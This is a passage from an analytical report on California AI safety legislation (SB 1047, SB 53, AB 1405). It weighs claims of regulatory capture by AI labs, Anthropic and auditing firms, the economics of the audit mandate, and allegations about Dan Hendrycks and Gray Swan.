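Some opponents suspected Musk had another motive for supporting the bill. Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, joked that Musk had moved out of California and then supported a bill that would hurt the state. Mowshowitz replied that xAI was still in California and that the bill would have applied to it.

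Musk founded xAI in 2023, and it was still trying to catch up with OpenAI and Google. If it trained a covered model, it would be the kind of well-funded newcomer that, according to the entrenchment charge, the bill's fixed costs would hurt. His support is therefore some evidence against that charge, but not strong evidence, because he had other possible reasons for supporting the bill. He had warned about AI for years, he was suing OpenAI, and Hendrycks advised xAI on safety.

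### Can a company oppose a rule that helps it?

Supporters of SB 1047 argued that companies do not lobby against rules that would make them money. Mowshowitz's guide to the bill lists Amazon, OpenAI, Google and Meta as opponents. He found it implausible that the bill's requirements would help large companies against small ones, since they applied only to large companies and those companies opposed them. After OpenAI published its letter, he asked critics who had predicted that OpenAI would gain a permanent monopoly to withdraw the claim.

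The opposition of OpenAI, Google and Meta is strong evidence against a plot by the labs. If they had secretly wanted the bill, opposing it for show would have been a serious risk, since it could have helped to defeat the bill. Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, had made the capture charge, but six weeks later, in August, the firm told Wiener in a letter that nearly every major developer and investor had concerns about the bill. The letter also warned of "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles for a competitive industry" (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). A rule can still favor large companies that dislike it, but the letter is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were behind the bill.

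The companies' opposition is weaker evidence about the bill's effects. Suppose, using invented figures, that a large lab expects SB 1047 to cost it $50 million in compliance and legal risk, but also expects to earn an extra $20 million because some competitors will give up. The lab would oppose the bill because it would be $30 million worse off, even though the bill would weaken its competitors. From a company's opposition, we can infer only that it expects to lose more than it gains.

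A company might also oppose a bill for reasons that have little to do with its direct costs. It might fear that other states would copy the law, hope for a weaker federal law instead, or simply dislike regulation. The journalist Dylan Matthews, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought it strange that so many reporters treated the labs' opposition as odd, since companies usually resist regulation of their products.

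Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported a fear that legal risk would lead companies like Meta to stop releasing open models. The companies' positions are more informative about this fear. If the effect had been large, Meta should have opposed the bill, and companies that sold access to closed models should have been more favorable because they stood to gain customers.

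Meta opposed the bill partly for this reason. But OpenAI and Google also opposed it, even though they kept their best models closed, which suggests that they did not expect the benefit to outweigh the bill's burdens.

Anthropic also kept its models closed, and its position fits the prediction better. Its own proposal would have kept developers liable for some disasters caused by other people's misuse, which would have been a particular problem for Meta and its open models. Anthropic gave a safety reason for the proposal. Its support for liability could reflect worry about misuse or a desire to make open models riskier to release, and its letters cannot show which motive mattered more.

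### Liability, licensing and watermarks

The large labs resisted some types of regulation more than others. Liability was one of the industry's main objections to SB 1047. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, told CalMatters that "liability is alien to tech" and that this was what worried the companies. He had an interest in describing the opposition this way, but the industry's own letters support his account.

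The California Chamber of Commerce argued that liability should rest with the person who intended to do harm, according to the State Assembly's June committee analysis. On 23 August, after the amendments, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and other trade groups still complained of "untenable liability risks on developers" in a notice to Assembly members (CCIA, 2024).

Opponents also complained that the bill regulated how companies developed models instead of the harm people caused with them, as Kohler explains in the Carnegie Endowment commentary. Anthropic's proposal met much of this objection by moving enforcement to after a catastrophe. But it did not give the trade groups what they wanted, because it left developers partly responsible for what users did.

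Liability is not an obvious way to protect large companies. A lab with hundreds of millions of users has more chances to cause harm than a newcomer with few, and it has more money to pay damages. A large award could bankrupt a small company, whose shareholders would lose only what they had invested, while Google would probably have to pay in full.

Licensing is a more plausible barrier to competition. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to a Senate subcommittee that Congress create an agency that could grant and revoke licenses to develop AI above a certain level of capability. A newcomer would then need the government's permission before it could compete, while the established labs would probably already have theirs. Delays would cost the newcomer money and give the established labs more time to sell their products.

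Altman said at the time that small startups and open-source models below the threshold should be exempt, so his proposal would not have affected most companies either. But it would have let a regulator decide who could enter the top of the market. SB 1047 would not have done that, because developers would not have needed the state's approval to release a model.

OpenAI proposed licensing in 2023, then in 2024 opposed SB 1047, which did not require it. This fits the theory that companies prefer rules that protect them from competition. It also fits OpenAI's stated preference for federal regulation, since Altman made the 2023 proposal to Congress. OpenAI did not repeat the proposal in its letter to Wiener.

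OpenAI did support another California bill that summer, AB 3211, which would have required companies to label or watermark AI-generated content. Unlike SB 1047, it would have covered AI developers of any size, so it could have imposed costs on startups directly.

Mowshowitz thought that OpenAI might have supported AB 3211 to head off other bills, to gain an advantage over competitors, or because it believed in the policy. OpenAI had an unreleased tool for watermarking ChatGPT's text that it considered 99.9 percent effective, and he knew of no other company with similar technology. A law requiring such a tool could have been very useful to OpenAI.

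This explanation has two problems. Legislators had narrowed AB 3211 to images, video and audio, so a tool for watermarking text would no longer have helped, and Mowshowitz did not know whether OpenAI supported the bill before or after that change. One of his readers also doubted that watermarking was difficult enough to keep competitors out. Still, OpenAI did support AB 3211, which had no size threshold and so fits the theory of raising rivals' costs much better than SB 1047 does.

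### How the labs responded to SB 53

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, tested whether the labs would accept a law without SB 1047's approach to liability. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risk. It also requires developers to report serious safety incidents and protects whistleblowers. It omits SB 1047's general duty to take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe and does not require outside audits.

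Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, praising it for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" that it thought had "plagued" the previous year's efforts. Meta was also more positive than before. In TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, a company spokesperson describes the bill as a step toward balanced regulation, though one that needed improvement.

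In August, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed up to comparable federal or European ones. This would have reduced OpenAI's costs, but the company was not asking for a barrier to competitors.

The trade groups were less supportive. A California State Assembly analysis from September 2025 lists Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group as opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, as did the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. A company's own statements therefore did not always match those of the groups that lobbied for it.

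The labs' softer response to SB 53 supports the view that liability was a large part of their objection to SB 1047, but does not prove it, because other things had changed too. Legislators cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and the new bill built on the recommendations of Newsom's working group. In a California State Senate press release, Wiener's office also presented the bill as a way to write existing voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law and create a "level playing field".

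SB 53 was also close to what Anthropic had proposed in July 2024. Developers could largely decide what to put in their safety plans, and the state would mainly enforce honesty and compliance with those plans. Developers generally had 15 days to report an incident, the period Anthropic had requested. Legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, another change Anthropic had wanted in SB 1047. The new law had no customer checks for computing clusters. But it left out Anthropic's proposal to make developers share liability for a catastrophe.

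These similarities suggest that the company had influence, although other businesses and the working group also favored a lighter approach. They do not show that the law favors large labs over small ones, since its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations still has to publish some information about it and report serious incidents, but does not have to publish a full plan for managing catastrophic risk.

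SB 53 therefore imposes lower fixed costs on newcomers than SB 1047 would have. A startup that raised enough money to train a leading model would face fewer requirements than OpenAI or Google until its revenue grew.

In one respect, however, SB 53 could reach more small companies than SB 1047. It has no minimum training cost, so more developers will pass its threshold of 10^26 operations as computing gets cheaper. Midha's prediction about cheaper computing, which was wrong about SB 1047, could therefore prove right about SB 53. Those developers would have only the lighter duties, so a serious burden is unlikely. This judgment is based on the law's text rather than on data about what companies have spent since it took effect in January 2026.

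### The accusation against Anthropic

Anthropic drew criticism for supporting regulation. After its letter to Newsom in August 2024, one opponent of SB 1047 called for a boycott and described the bill as an Anthropic plot. Mowshowitz reports that Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, warned that the company's customers would notice its views. If supporting the bill was a business strategy, it immediately put business at risk, because many of those customers were startups.

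David Sacks, a venture investor who was then President Trump's AI adviser, made a similar accusation in October 2025. Responding on X to an essay by Clark about his fears of advanced AI, Sacks wrote that Anthropic was pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly responsible for a wave of state regulation that was damaging startups.

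Amodei replied a week later in a company statement that Anthropic preferred a federal standard and had supported SB 53 because Congress had not passed one. He pointed out that the law exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its main requirements, and said that Anthropic had supported this exemption to protect startups. He added that harming startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers.

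Sacks was right that Anthropic lobbied for regulation and influenced it, but the history of SB 1047 does not support his claim that the company was mainly responsible for state regulation. Wiener introduced that bill with other sponsors, and Anthropic refused to support it until he had weakened it. The exemption in SB 53 is also strong evidence against the claim that Anthropic used that law to hurt startups.

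Anthropic could still benefit from SB 53 in other ways. The law requires Anthropic's largest competitors to do things Anthropic was already doing, and it may reduce demand for stricter rules. Supporting the law also helps Anthropic's reputation for taking safety seriously. These are commercial interests, but they concern competition with companies such as Meta and Google, which can easily afford to comply.

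## Would the bill have created a market for AI safety audits and testing?

The charge that SB 1047 would have created customers for auditors and testing firms starts from a complaint about cost. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for the hearing on 18 June, quotes a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce that expected "high compliance costs". What developers spend on compliance is income for lawyers, auditors and other suppliers, so anyone who expected high costs had reason to ask who would receive the money.

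The best-known version of the charge concerned Gray Swan, which sold AI security tools, but the argument applies to any firm that could have sold audits or safety tests. In Yandle's theory, these firms would be the bootleggers, and people worried about catastrophe would be the Baptists. The argument's strength depends on what the bill would have made developers buy that they were not already buying, and on who added that requirement.

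### How audits became compulsory

The bill included outside auditors from early on, but it would not have required developers to get their approval. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047*, an analysis of the April version, describes a process for accrediting third parties, who could certify that a developer was complying. The Frontier Model Division, the planned regulator, would have run the accreditation process.

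The California Legislature's 5 June text still described this accreditation as "optional". It also required developers to conduct audits, "including through third parties as appropriate". A cautious developer might have hired an outside firm, but one that thought its own staff could do the job would have had a good argument for using them.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, changed this at its hearing on 18 June. Its amendments would have required a developer, from 1 January 2028, to obtain a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before using a covered model or making it available. The same rule would have applied to modified versions that the developer had trained. The developer would also have had to include a certificate in its annual filing with the Division. The Division would have accredited auditors for three years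 at a time.

This version lasted about two weeks. The text of 3 July, published the day after the Assembly Judiciary Committee's hearing, replaced the certificate and the accreditation scheme with a yearly independent audit, still starting in 2028. It also required the Division to issue guidance on how to conduct the audit.

In August legislators brought the start date forward by two years, to 1 January 2026. They also removed the Division from the bill and gave the job of regulating audits to the Government Operations Agency, which would have had to issue binding rules by 1 January 2027.

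| Version | Outside audits |
|---|---|
| April text | Optional, with a state scheme to accredit auditors |
| 5 June | Accreditation still optional; developers had to conduct audits, using third parties "as appropriate" |
| Committee amendments, 18 June | Certificate from an accredited auditor required before use or release, from 2028 |
| 3 July | Annual independent audit from 2028; no certificate or accreditation |
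| Final text | Annual independent audit from 2026; binding state rules due by 2027 |

The June version would have been by far the best for auditors because it would have let them charge high prices. A company that had spent $100 million training a model would have lost money every week it waited for a certificate. Only accredited firms could have issued one, and there might have been very few of them at first.

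The final version gave auditors less power. A critical report could have embarrassed a developer and helped the Attorney General, but the developer would not have needed an auditor's approval to release a model. Any firm able to conduct an independent audit to professional standards could have competed for the work, at least until the state wrote its rules. But auditors would have had their first paying customers two years earlier than under the previous version.

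### Who wanted the mandate?

The committee's analysis presents compulsory audits as the committee's own amendment. It does not give a specific reason for them, but it begins with an open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned that those companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". If the committee agreed, it had an obvious reason not to let developers check their own compliance.

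Wiener accepted the committee's amendments at the start of the hearing. According to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), he mentioned the end of the limited duty exemption and of "covered guidance", then referred members to the analysis for the rest. He did not mention audits, and neither did Sneha Revanur of Encode Justice or Ari Kagan of Economic Security California Action, who testified for the sponsors. The CAIS Action Fund's representative only registered its support, and the part of its letter quoted in the analysis is about safety and "leveling the playing field for academics and startups".

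The opponents did not discuss audits either. Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce objected to the thresholds, the shutdown requirement, developers' liability for misuse, the penalties and the Division's wider powers. But Daylami had just received the amendments and was still reading them.

This doesn't prove that the sponsors were indifferent to the audits. Legislators, staff and sponsors usually negotiate amendments in private, and a sponsor that liked an amendment would have had no reason to argue about it in public. But Wiener and the sponsors had promoted the bill for four months before the committee added compulsory audits. This is evidence that the sponsors didn't design the bill to create customers for auditors, and it matters for judging Hendrycks's position.

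The August change is harder to interpret. It came in a round of amendments that Tech Policy Press describes as following "industry engagement". Those amendments also weakened the provisions for enforcing the bill before harm occurs, and the earlier audit date may have been meant to make up for that. That would be a sensible trade, but the bill's successive texts do not record who proposed the new date or why. The sponsors may have wanted audits sooner, even though the mandate itself came from the committee.

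Another possible motive for using private auditors came up at the hearing. Assembly member Jacqui Irwin, who had worked on cybersecurity, thought the Division would struggle to hire people with enough technical expertise. Wiener agreed that government in general had this problem and said the state would have to pay competitive salaries. Outside audits would have moved some of the expert work to private firms at the developers' expense. This would have saved California money and brought the firms business without anyone having intended to enrich them.

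### What an auditor would have checked

The auditor would have checked whether the developer had met its duties under the bill's main section, from securing the model to following its own safety protocol. The developer would have had to give the auditor any unredacted documents needed for this.

Suppose a developer promised in its protocol to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and to delay release if it could. The auditor would have looked for records showing that the developer ran the test before release and acted on the result, but would not have had to question the model about pathogens itself. The auditor would also have looked at whether the executive responsible for safety had enough authority to stop a launch.

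The California Legislature required the auditor's report to include:

- a detailed assessment of what the developer had done to comply;
- any violations the auditor found, with recommendations for improvement;
- an assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff had the power to enforce compliance;
- the lead auditor's signature certifying the results.

The developer then had to publish the report, redacting only as needed to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. The Attorney General could ask for the full version.

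One of the duties an auditor would have checked was to take reasonable care in evaluating whether the model posed an unreasonable risk. An auditor could hardly judge that without knowing what makes a good test, and a report that only confirmed that a test existed would have been of little use if the test was bad. The best auditors would have needed technical expertise, so firms with experience in safety testing would have had an advantage over ordinary accountants. An accounting firm could have closed the gap by hiring specialists or paying a testing firm to advise it.

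The clause's weak point was the auditor's independence. The developer would have chosen the auditor and paid it every year, so an auditor that was too strict could have lost a customer. Financial auditing has the same problem. In 2000, the year before the energy company Enron collapsed, its auditor Arthur Andersen earned about as much from other work for Enron as from auditing its accounts.

A firm that sold safety tests to a developer and then audited the same developer would have been partly judging its own work. The bill's final text required an "independent" audit but did not define the word. It left the details to the Government Operations Agency, whose rules had to protect the "integrity, independence, efficiency, and effectiveness" of audits and be consistent with federal guidance. Those rules were due a year after the first audits, so in 2026 developers and auditors would have had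 to rely on professional best practices, which people would have disagreed about because AI auditing was so new.

Auditors would also have faced legal risks. The August amendments would have banned them from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in a report, and the Attorney General could have sought penalties of up to $10 million for related violations. The penalty clause seems to cite the wrong paragraph, the one on publishing reports rather than the one on misrepresentation, so a court might have had to work out what legislators meant. A firm paid $500,000 for an audit would still have had to consider a possible penalty 20 times as large. Some firms might have stayed out of the market, and the rest would probably have raised their prices to cover insurance and legal advice.

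### Why safety testing was different

Much of the suspicion about a compliance industry concerned safety testing, in which people try to make a model do something dangerous or get around its safeguards. The final text let developers run these tests in-house, so the annual audit was the only service the bill required them to buy from an independent firm.

Earlier versions came closer to requiring outside testers. The 5 June text required a developer's testing procedure to take account of modifications "performed by third-party experts intending to demonstrate" hazardous abilities. This could mean that developers had to bring in outside experts to modify the model and see what it could do, or only that they had to consider what such experts might achieve. The stricter reading would have directly created paid work for testing firms.

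On 18 June, the committee made audits compulsory and deleted the reference to third-party experts. The testing procedure then only had to assess the risks of later modifications, whoever made them. The amendments therefore created a guaranteed market for auditors but removed the best basis for one for testers, which makes it less likely that the aim was to help companies that sold safety tests.

Two other provisions mentioned third parties without requiring a developer to pay them. A developer would have had to keep records detailed enough for third parties to repeat its tests, which would have made outside testing easier. Its annual statement would also have had to give contact details for any third parties it had relied on to validate compliance.

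### How large would the audit market have been?

The simplest estimate of the market's size is the number of covered developers times the price of an audit. The bill would have required each developer to hire an auditor once a year, so a company with several covered models could probably have had them all reviewed in one audit.

Nobody knew either number in 2024, so the figures below are assumptions chosen to cover a wide range. The middle price, $500,000, comes from the lightly traded prediction market mentioned earlier, whose traders thought an audit would probably cost less.

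| Case | Covered developers | Price of an audit | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | $250,000 | $1.25 million |
| Middle | 10 | $500,000 | $5 million |
| High | 30 | $2 million | $60 million |

Ten covered developers would each have spent more than $100 million on computing power for at least one model, unless they qualified by fine-tuning someone else's. Their combined spending would have been over $1 billion, compared with $5 million for audits. Even in the high case, audit spending would have been only about 2 percent of what 30 developers would have spent to reach the threshold.

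The June version would have created a larger market because developers would have needed a certificate before releasing each model. If ten developers had each released three covered models or modified versions a year, they would have needed 30 certificates. At $500,000 each, these would have cost $15 million, three times the middle-case total. The July amendments therefore shrank the potential market as well as weakening the auditors' bargaining position.

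A market of $5 million a year is tiny for an industry but could matter a great deal to a small company. A startup with ten employees might support itself on two or three audit contracts. A firm that had audited OpenAI or Google could also have used this to attract other customers. Investors might have expected other states to copy California, or AI spending to grow until many more companies passed the threshold. These are real commercial motives, but the estimate makes it hard to believe that the audit clause alone would have enriched a whole industry.

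Competition would also have limited profits. Large accounting firms already sell compliance audits to technology companies, and they have the insurance, staff and client relationships that an AI safety startup lacks. They could have taken much of the work, using specialists for the technical parts.

### Demand for tests and other services

Developers might also have bought services that SB 1047 didn't require. In a lawsuit, a court would have considered how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed its model's risks. A developer with favorable results from a respected outside tester would have been in a better position than one relying only on its own employees, who had an interest in releasing the model, so company lawyers might well have recommended outside tests.

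The leading labs' practices could have had a similar effect, because courts would have compared developers' protocols. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all used outside testers, other developers would have had a reason to do the same.

The best public estimate of what testing cost came from Chris Painter, the policy director of METR, whom Wiener had brought to the June hearing to answer technical questions. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Wiener said it had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic. Painter told the committee that METR took no position on legislation. He estimated that testing for the bill's hazardous capabilities took weeks and cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and "single-digit millions", which he said would be a single-digit percentage of the cost of a $100 million training run.

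If ten developers each tested two covered models a year at $3 million a model, they would spend $60 million, much more than on audits in the middle case above. Outside firms would earn $15 million if they did a quarter of that work. The $3 million is within Painter's range, but the other numbers are assumptions, and the share of work sent outside is little better than a guess.

The large labs had already promised to do such tests, so most of this spending would probably have happened without the bill, and the bill would have added less than these totals to the testing market. It might still have made spending more reliable, since a company can drop a voluntary program when money is short. Wiener made this argument at the hearing, warning that future executives might face more pressure to make a profit. Testing firms would also have preferred customers who could not easily cancel.

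Some of the money would have gone to businesses that had little to do with AI safety research. Developers would have had to protect their models from theft, including by "advanced persistent threats" (skilled, well-funded attackers such as foreign intelligence services), which could have meant large orders for cybersecurity companies. Operators of big computing clusters would have had to identify certain customers and keep records for seven years, which is work for firms that verify identities. Almost every duty would also have required legal advice.

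These suppliers might have earned more from SB 1047 than the auditors. Someone looking for the bill's bootleggers should therefore look at law firms and cybersecurity companies as well as AI safety startups. But nearly any safety law creates this sort of business, and the prospect of fees is not evidence that lawyers were behind the bill.

### What the list of supporters is worth as evidence

The committee's analysis lists 39 organizations in support of SB 1047, including the three co-sponsors. Many worked on AI safety. For example, Redwood Research and FAR AI do technical research, and ML Alignment & Theory Scholars trains new researchers. Gladstone AI is a company that advises governments on AI risks. The list also includes two venture capital firms, Lionheart Ventures and Mythos Ventures.

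Some of these groups may have expected to gain. A research organization that knows how to test models could sell that service, and a venture fund could own shares in a company that sells it. A nonprofit cannot pay profits to owners, but it can use income from contracts to hire people and expand. Stricter rules on AI would also have made all these groups more influential, whether or not they earned anything from audits.

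The list of registered supporters doesn't show who had a financial stake in AI audits or testing, because supporters don't have to disclose their financial interests when they register. To show that Lionheart Ventures or Mythos Ventures had a stake in the audit clause, a critic would need to show that the fund, when it backed the bill, owned shares in a company that sold audits or tests. The list can help critics decide which portfolios to check.

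The timing also weakens the inference. The organizations on the list registered in time for the 18 June analysis, the document that proposed making audits compulsory. At that point they could only have read the 5 June version of the bill, which made accreditation optional. They may have hoped for a mandate or heard that one was coming, but it is unlikely that most of them supported SB 1047 because of a requirement it did not yet contain.

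Many of the smaller organizations may only have signed a joint letter. The analysis quotes a letter from a coalition of "labs, startups, and other entities" that included The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit. In the quoted passage, the coalition praises the bill's clear standards for the largest developers and does not mention audits.

The list also includes organizations that would be surprising in a lobby for the compliance industry, such as the California council of the Service Employees International Union, the Latino Community Foundation, Indivisible CA StateStrong and Chapman University. It does not include any of the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, PwC, EY and KPMG), which were among the companies best placed to sell annual audits. They might have stayed quiet to avoid offending clients in the technology industry, but a business that expects to make a lot of money from a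 law usually has some reason to support it.

It is risky to guess a group's motives from its name on a list of supporters or opponents. SB 1047's opponents included the Flasher Barricade Association, a trade group for companies that manage traffic around roadworks, and the California Land Title Association. Neither had an obvious stake in how OpenAI tests its models. Business groups often join coalitions led by the Chamber of Commerce because they dislike regulation in general, and AI safety groups may have supported the bill simply because they thought it would make AI safer.

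### Audits after the veto

If a compliance lobby had been behind the audit clause, it should have tried again when Wiener returned with SB 53 in 2025. That summer, an Assembly version of SB 53 would have required the largest developers to hire outside auditors every year from 2030. Legislators removed the requirement in September, and the law Newsom signed does not require outside audits.

Delaying the audit clause until 2030 would have been a poor result for businesses hoping to sell audits, and losing it entirely was worse. This suggests that any such businesses had little influence in Sacramento, at least compared with the developers who would have paid them. The outcome is weaker evidence of what those businesses wanted, because lobbyists often fail.

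The Assembly Privacy Committee seems to have had a lasting interest in audits. In 2025 a California State Assembly analysis included third-party auditing in its summary of what SB 1047 would have done. The same year Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1405, a bill to regulate AI auditors. According to a later analysis published by the California Legislature, her office compared them to financial auditors and argued that independent audits could identify risks and build public trust. The 2024 audit mandate seems more like an early example of this policy than a favor to SB 1047's sponsors.

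SB 1047 would have required AI developers to buy audits, while AB 1405 sets conditions for the people who sell them. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* describes a version that would require auditors, from 1 January 2027, to enroll with the Government Operations Agency and pay a fee before they conduct a "covered audit". A covered audit is an audit of an AI system that is conducted by an independent third party and required by another state law. SB 53 requires no such audits, so AB 1405 would not by itself have brought auditors any business from the developers that SB 53 regulates.

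Enrolling as an auditor looks fairly easy. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* lets individuals, partnerships and corporations act as auditors. An early version from the California Legislature requires their contact details, the types of AI they audit, and a description of their services in no more than 200 words. They can choose which qualifications to mention, but they must describe their procedures in enough detail for an outsider to judge whether they follow accepted industry practice.

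Enrollment is a much lower barrier than the accreditation that the committee proposed for SB 1047 in June 2024. Easy enrollment gives existing auditors little protection from competition, which should keep prices down, but it also does less to keep bad auditors out. To address this, Bauer-Kahan's bill sets what her office called minimum "transparency, competency, and ethical standards". The agency must also keep the reports it receives for as long as an auditor is enrolled and for ten years afterwards, and share them with other state agencies for enforcement. These rules bear on the problem that SB 1047 left to later regulations, which was how to make sure auditors are honest about the developers that pay them.

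Newsom reportedly signed AB 1405 and another bill on AI auditing, SB 813, in September 2026. The committee analyses describe versions from before the final votes, so some details may have changed.

SB 813 relies more on incentives. The original version, which the nonprofit Fathom promoted, would have let private organizations certify AI developers, who would have gained some protection from lawsuits in return. A California State Assembly analysis, apparently of the 2026 version, describes an "advanced safety standard" for AI systems that go well beyond the minimum legal requirements. Such a standard makes most sense as a reward for companies that volunteer. According to the analysis, the bill would also allow universities and nonprofits to act as auditors, so some of the income could go to organizations without shareholders.

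A voluntary scheme can still create a market if the reward is valuable enough. Companies might pay for an audit to reassure customers or strengthen their position in court, even if they had not trained a $100 million model. A firm hoping to build a large auditing business could therefore gain more from a scheme like SB 813 than from SB 1047, which would have given it only a few customers.

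## What did critics allege about Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan?

Critics accused Dan Hendrycks, the head of CAIS, of promoting a law that would bring customers to Gray Swan, a startup he had co-founded.

Brandon Gorrell made the case in detail in *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA’s AI Bill* (2024), an article for Pirate Wires, which covers technology and politics. The main events took place over about three weeks.

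| Date (2024) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 July | Hendrycks testifies for the bill before the Assembly Judiciary Committee |
| 16 July | Gray Swan launches publicly |
| 17 July | Hendrycks replies on X to suggestions that he has a conflict of interest |
| 19 July | Gorrell's article appears |
| 25 July | Gray Swan announces that Hendrycks will give up his stake |

The copy of the article on the Pirate Wires site (2024) is dated Friday, 19 July, and puts Gray Swan's launch on "Tuesday". Another copy is dated 19 June, which must be a mistake because the article mentions the July hearing. Anyone relying on that date would think the accusation came before both the hearing and the launch.

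### Testimony for the bill

Each side at the hearing could call two main witnesses for about two minutes each, and Wiener called Hendrycks and Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice. In the transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), Hendrycks introduces himself as an AI researcher and the director of CAIS, and says CAIS's "sister organization" co-sponsors the bill.

Hendrycks then described his research, which included a mathematical function used in ChatGPT, several widely used tests of AI models' abilities, and an evaluation related to weapons of mass destruction that he had created with the company Scale AI. But he thought that technical research was not enough, and that SB 1047's "clear requirements around safety testing, security, and transparency" would give companies strong incentives to take safety seriously.

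Hendrycks spoke once more, when Wiener asked him to respond to Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who opposed the bill. Stoica had argued that public and commercial pressure would make companies test their models. Hendrycks said that voluntary commitments were not a reliable way to ensure safety, noting that Meta had disbanded its responsible AI team and that safety staff had left OpenAI.

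Hendrycks did not mention audits or Gray Swan, which was still in "stealth mode", meaning it operated without publicity. He did recommend mandatory safety testing, which was closer than auditing to what Gray Swan sold.

The committee's chair, Ash Kalra, opened the hearing with rules about speaking time and conduct, none of which required witnesses to disclose financial interests. Stoica named four companies he had co-founded and said that three of them were commercializing AI in some form. He did so to show his experience rather than to disclose his interests, but the committee still heard more about his business ties than about Hendrycks's.

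### The launch and the first replies

Gray Swan launched two weeks later with two products, Shade and Cygnet. Gorrell described them as AI safety tools that could be well placed to benefit from SB 1047. He based his explanation of how the company might profit on Shade, which he saw as a way to collect the safety data that an auditor would later need.

According to Pirate Wires, Gray Swan had won a British government contract worth about £129,000 to provide "robust safeguards and offensive cyber capability measurement". This meant helping to prevent misuse of AI models and measuring how useful they were for cyberattacks. Gorrell argued that the contract put Gray Swan close to British regulators, so the company could promote a law like SB 1047 in Britain and profit from it. But the contract also shows that the company could find a customer for this work without such a law.

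By the day after the launch, people on X were suggesting that Hendrycks had a conflict of interest. He replied that the bill's audits were like those of the accounting firm PwC, with auditors asking "did you actually do the stuff you said you did", not "was your testing good enough?"

In another reply, Hendrycks said it was "not the intention or the plan" for Gray Swan to offer the audits that SB 1047 required. He described himself as an adviser and said he was not involved in any such work at Gray Swan or anywhere else.

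### Gorrell's argument

Gorrell's article appeared two days later. Its argument had six steps:

1. Wiener contacted CAIS about regulating AI.
2. CAIS set up a lobbying arm, the CAIS Action Fund.
3. Wiener asked the fund to co-sponsor a bill, and the fund wrote SB 1047 "in all but name".
4. The bill required outside audits of large AI models, which would create a market for compliance services.
5. Gray Swan had developed products that it could sell in that market.
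6. Hendrycks appeared to have been deeply involved in the earlier steps, so he could profit from a market he had helped to create and gain power over AI safety standards.

The headline presents the conflict of interest as a fact, but in the article Gorrell wrote only that the connections revealed what "could be" a significant conflict and that Hendrycks "could stand to benefit financially". According to the summary above the article, one of the bill's co-sponsors might have a conflict, but the co-sponsor was the Action Fund, not Hendrycks.

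Gorrell also noted that CAIS had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker associated with effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good. The grants help explain why CAIS worked on the risk of human extinction. They are not evidence that Hendrycks would profit from the bill, because a grant to a nonprofit does not give its director a financial stake.

### How much of the bill did the Action Fund write?

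The evidence for the first three steps comes mainly from Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's lawyer. Gorrell quoted Calvin's May interview on The Cognitive Revolution's podcast *Emergency Pod*. Calvin said CAIS had created the fund partly because policymakers, including Wiener, kept contacting CAIS. American tax law restricts lobbying by charities such as CAIS, so a separate organization could work on legislation more directly.

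Calvin said that Wiener first published an "intent bill", which announces a plan to legislate without containing the full law, and then asked the sponsors to help develop it. Wiener told the Assembly Judiciary Committee that he introduced this intent bill in September 2023, with a detailed outline of what became SB 1047. His discussions with people working on AI had started early that year.

Calvin told Pirate Wires that CAIS created the fund after Wiener "approached us about being a co-sponsor", so the publication later corrected its account of these events. The article now says that Wiener contacted CAIS, CAIS set up the fund, and Wiener then asked the fund to be a co-sponsor.

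This does not quite match their quote from Calvin, which puts the request before the fund's creation. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with a podcast, Calvin said that Wiener contacted the Action Fund and the other two sponsors after publishing the intent bill. That account is closer to the corrected article.

In all these accounts, Wiener reached out first. CAIS does not seem to have created a lobbying arm and then looked for a legislator to carry its bill. However, Calvin worked for one of the sponsors and had an interest in presenting the bill as Wiener's idea.

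The phrase "in all but name" is harder to justify. When the podcast's host asked Calvin whom he meant by the bill's "author", Calvin said that the sponsors gave technical advice while Wiener and his staff "made the final call" on the bill's contents and direction. Gorrell quoted this answer and thought the question of who wrote the bill might be a matter of "semantics".

Who wrote the bill depends partly on what "wrote" means, since a person can write most of a document that someone else has the power to approve. In August, Calvin told 80,000 Hours that the sponsors had put "additional technical meat on the bones" of Wiener's plan. He also said Wiener was "very deeply in the details" and wanted to understand and agree with the approach. The Action Fund clearly had a substantial part in the drafting, but it shared this work with two other sponsors and worked from an outline Wiener had already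 published.

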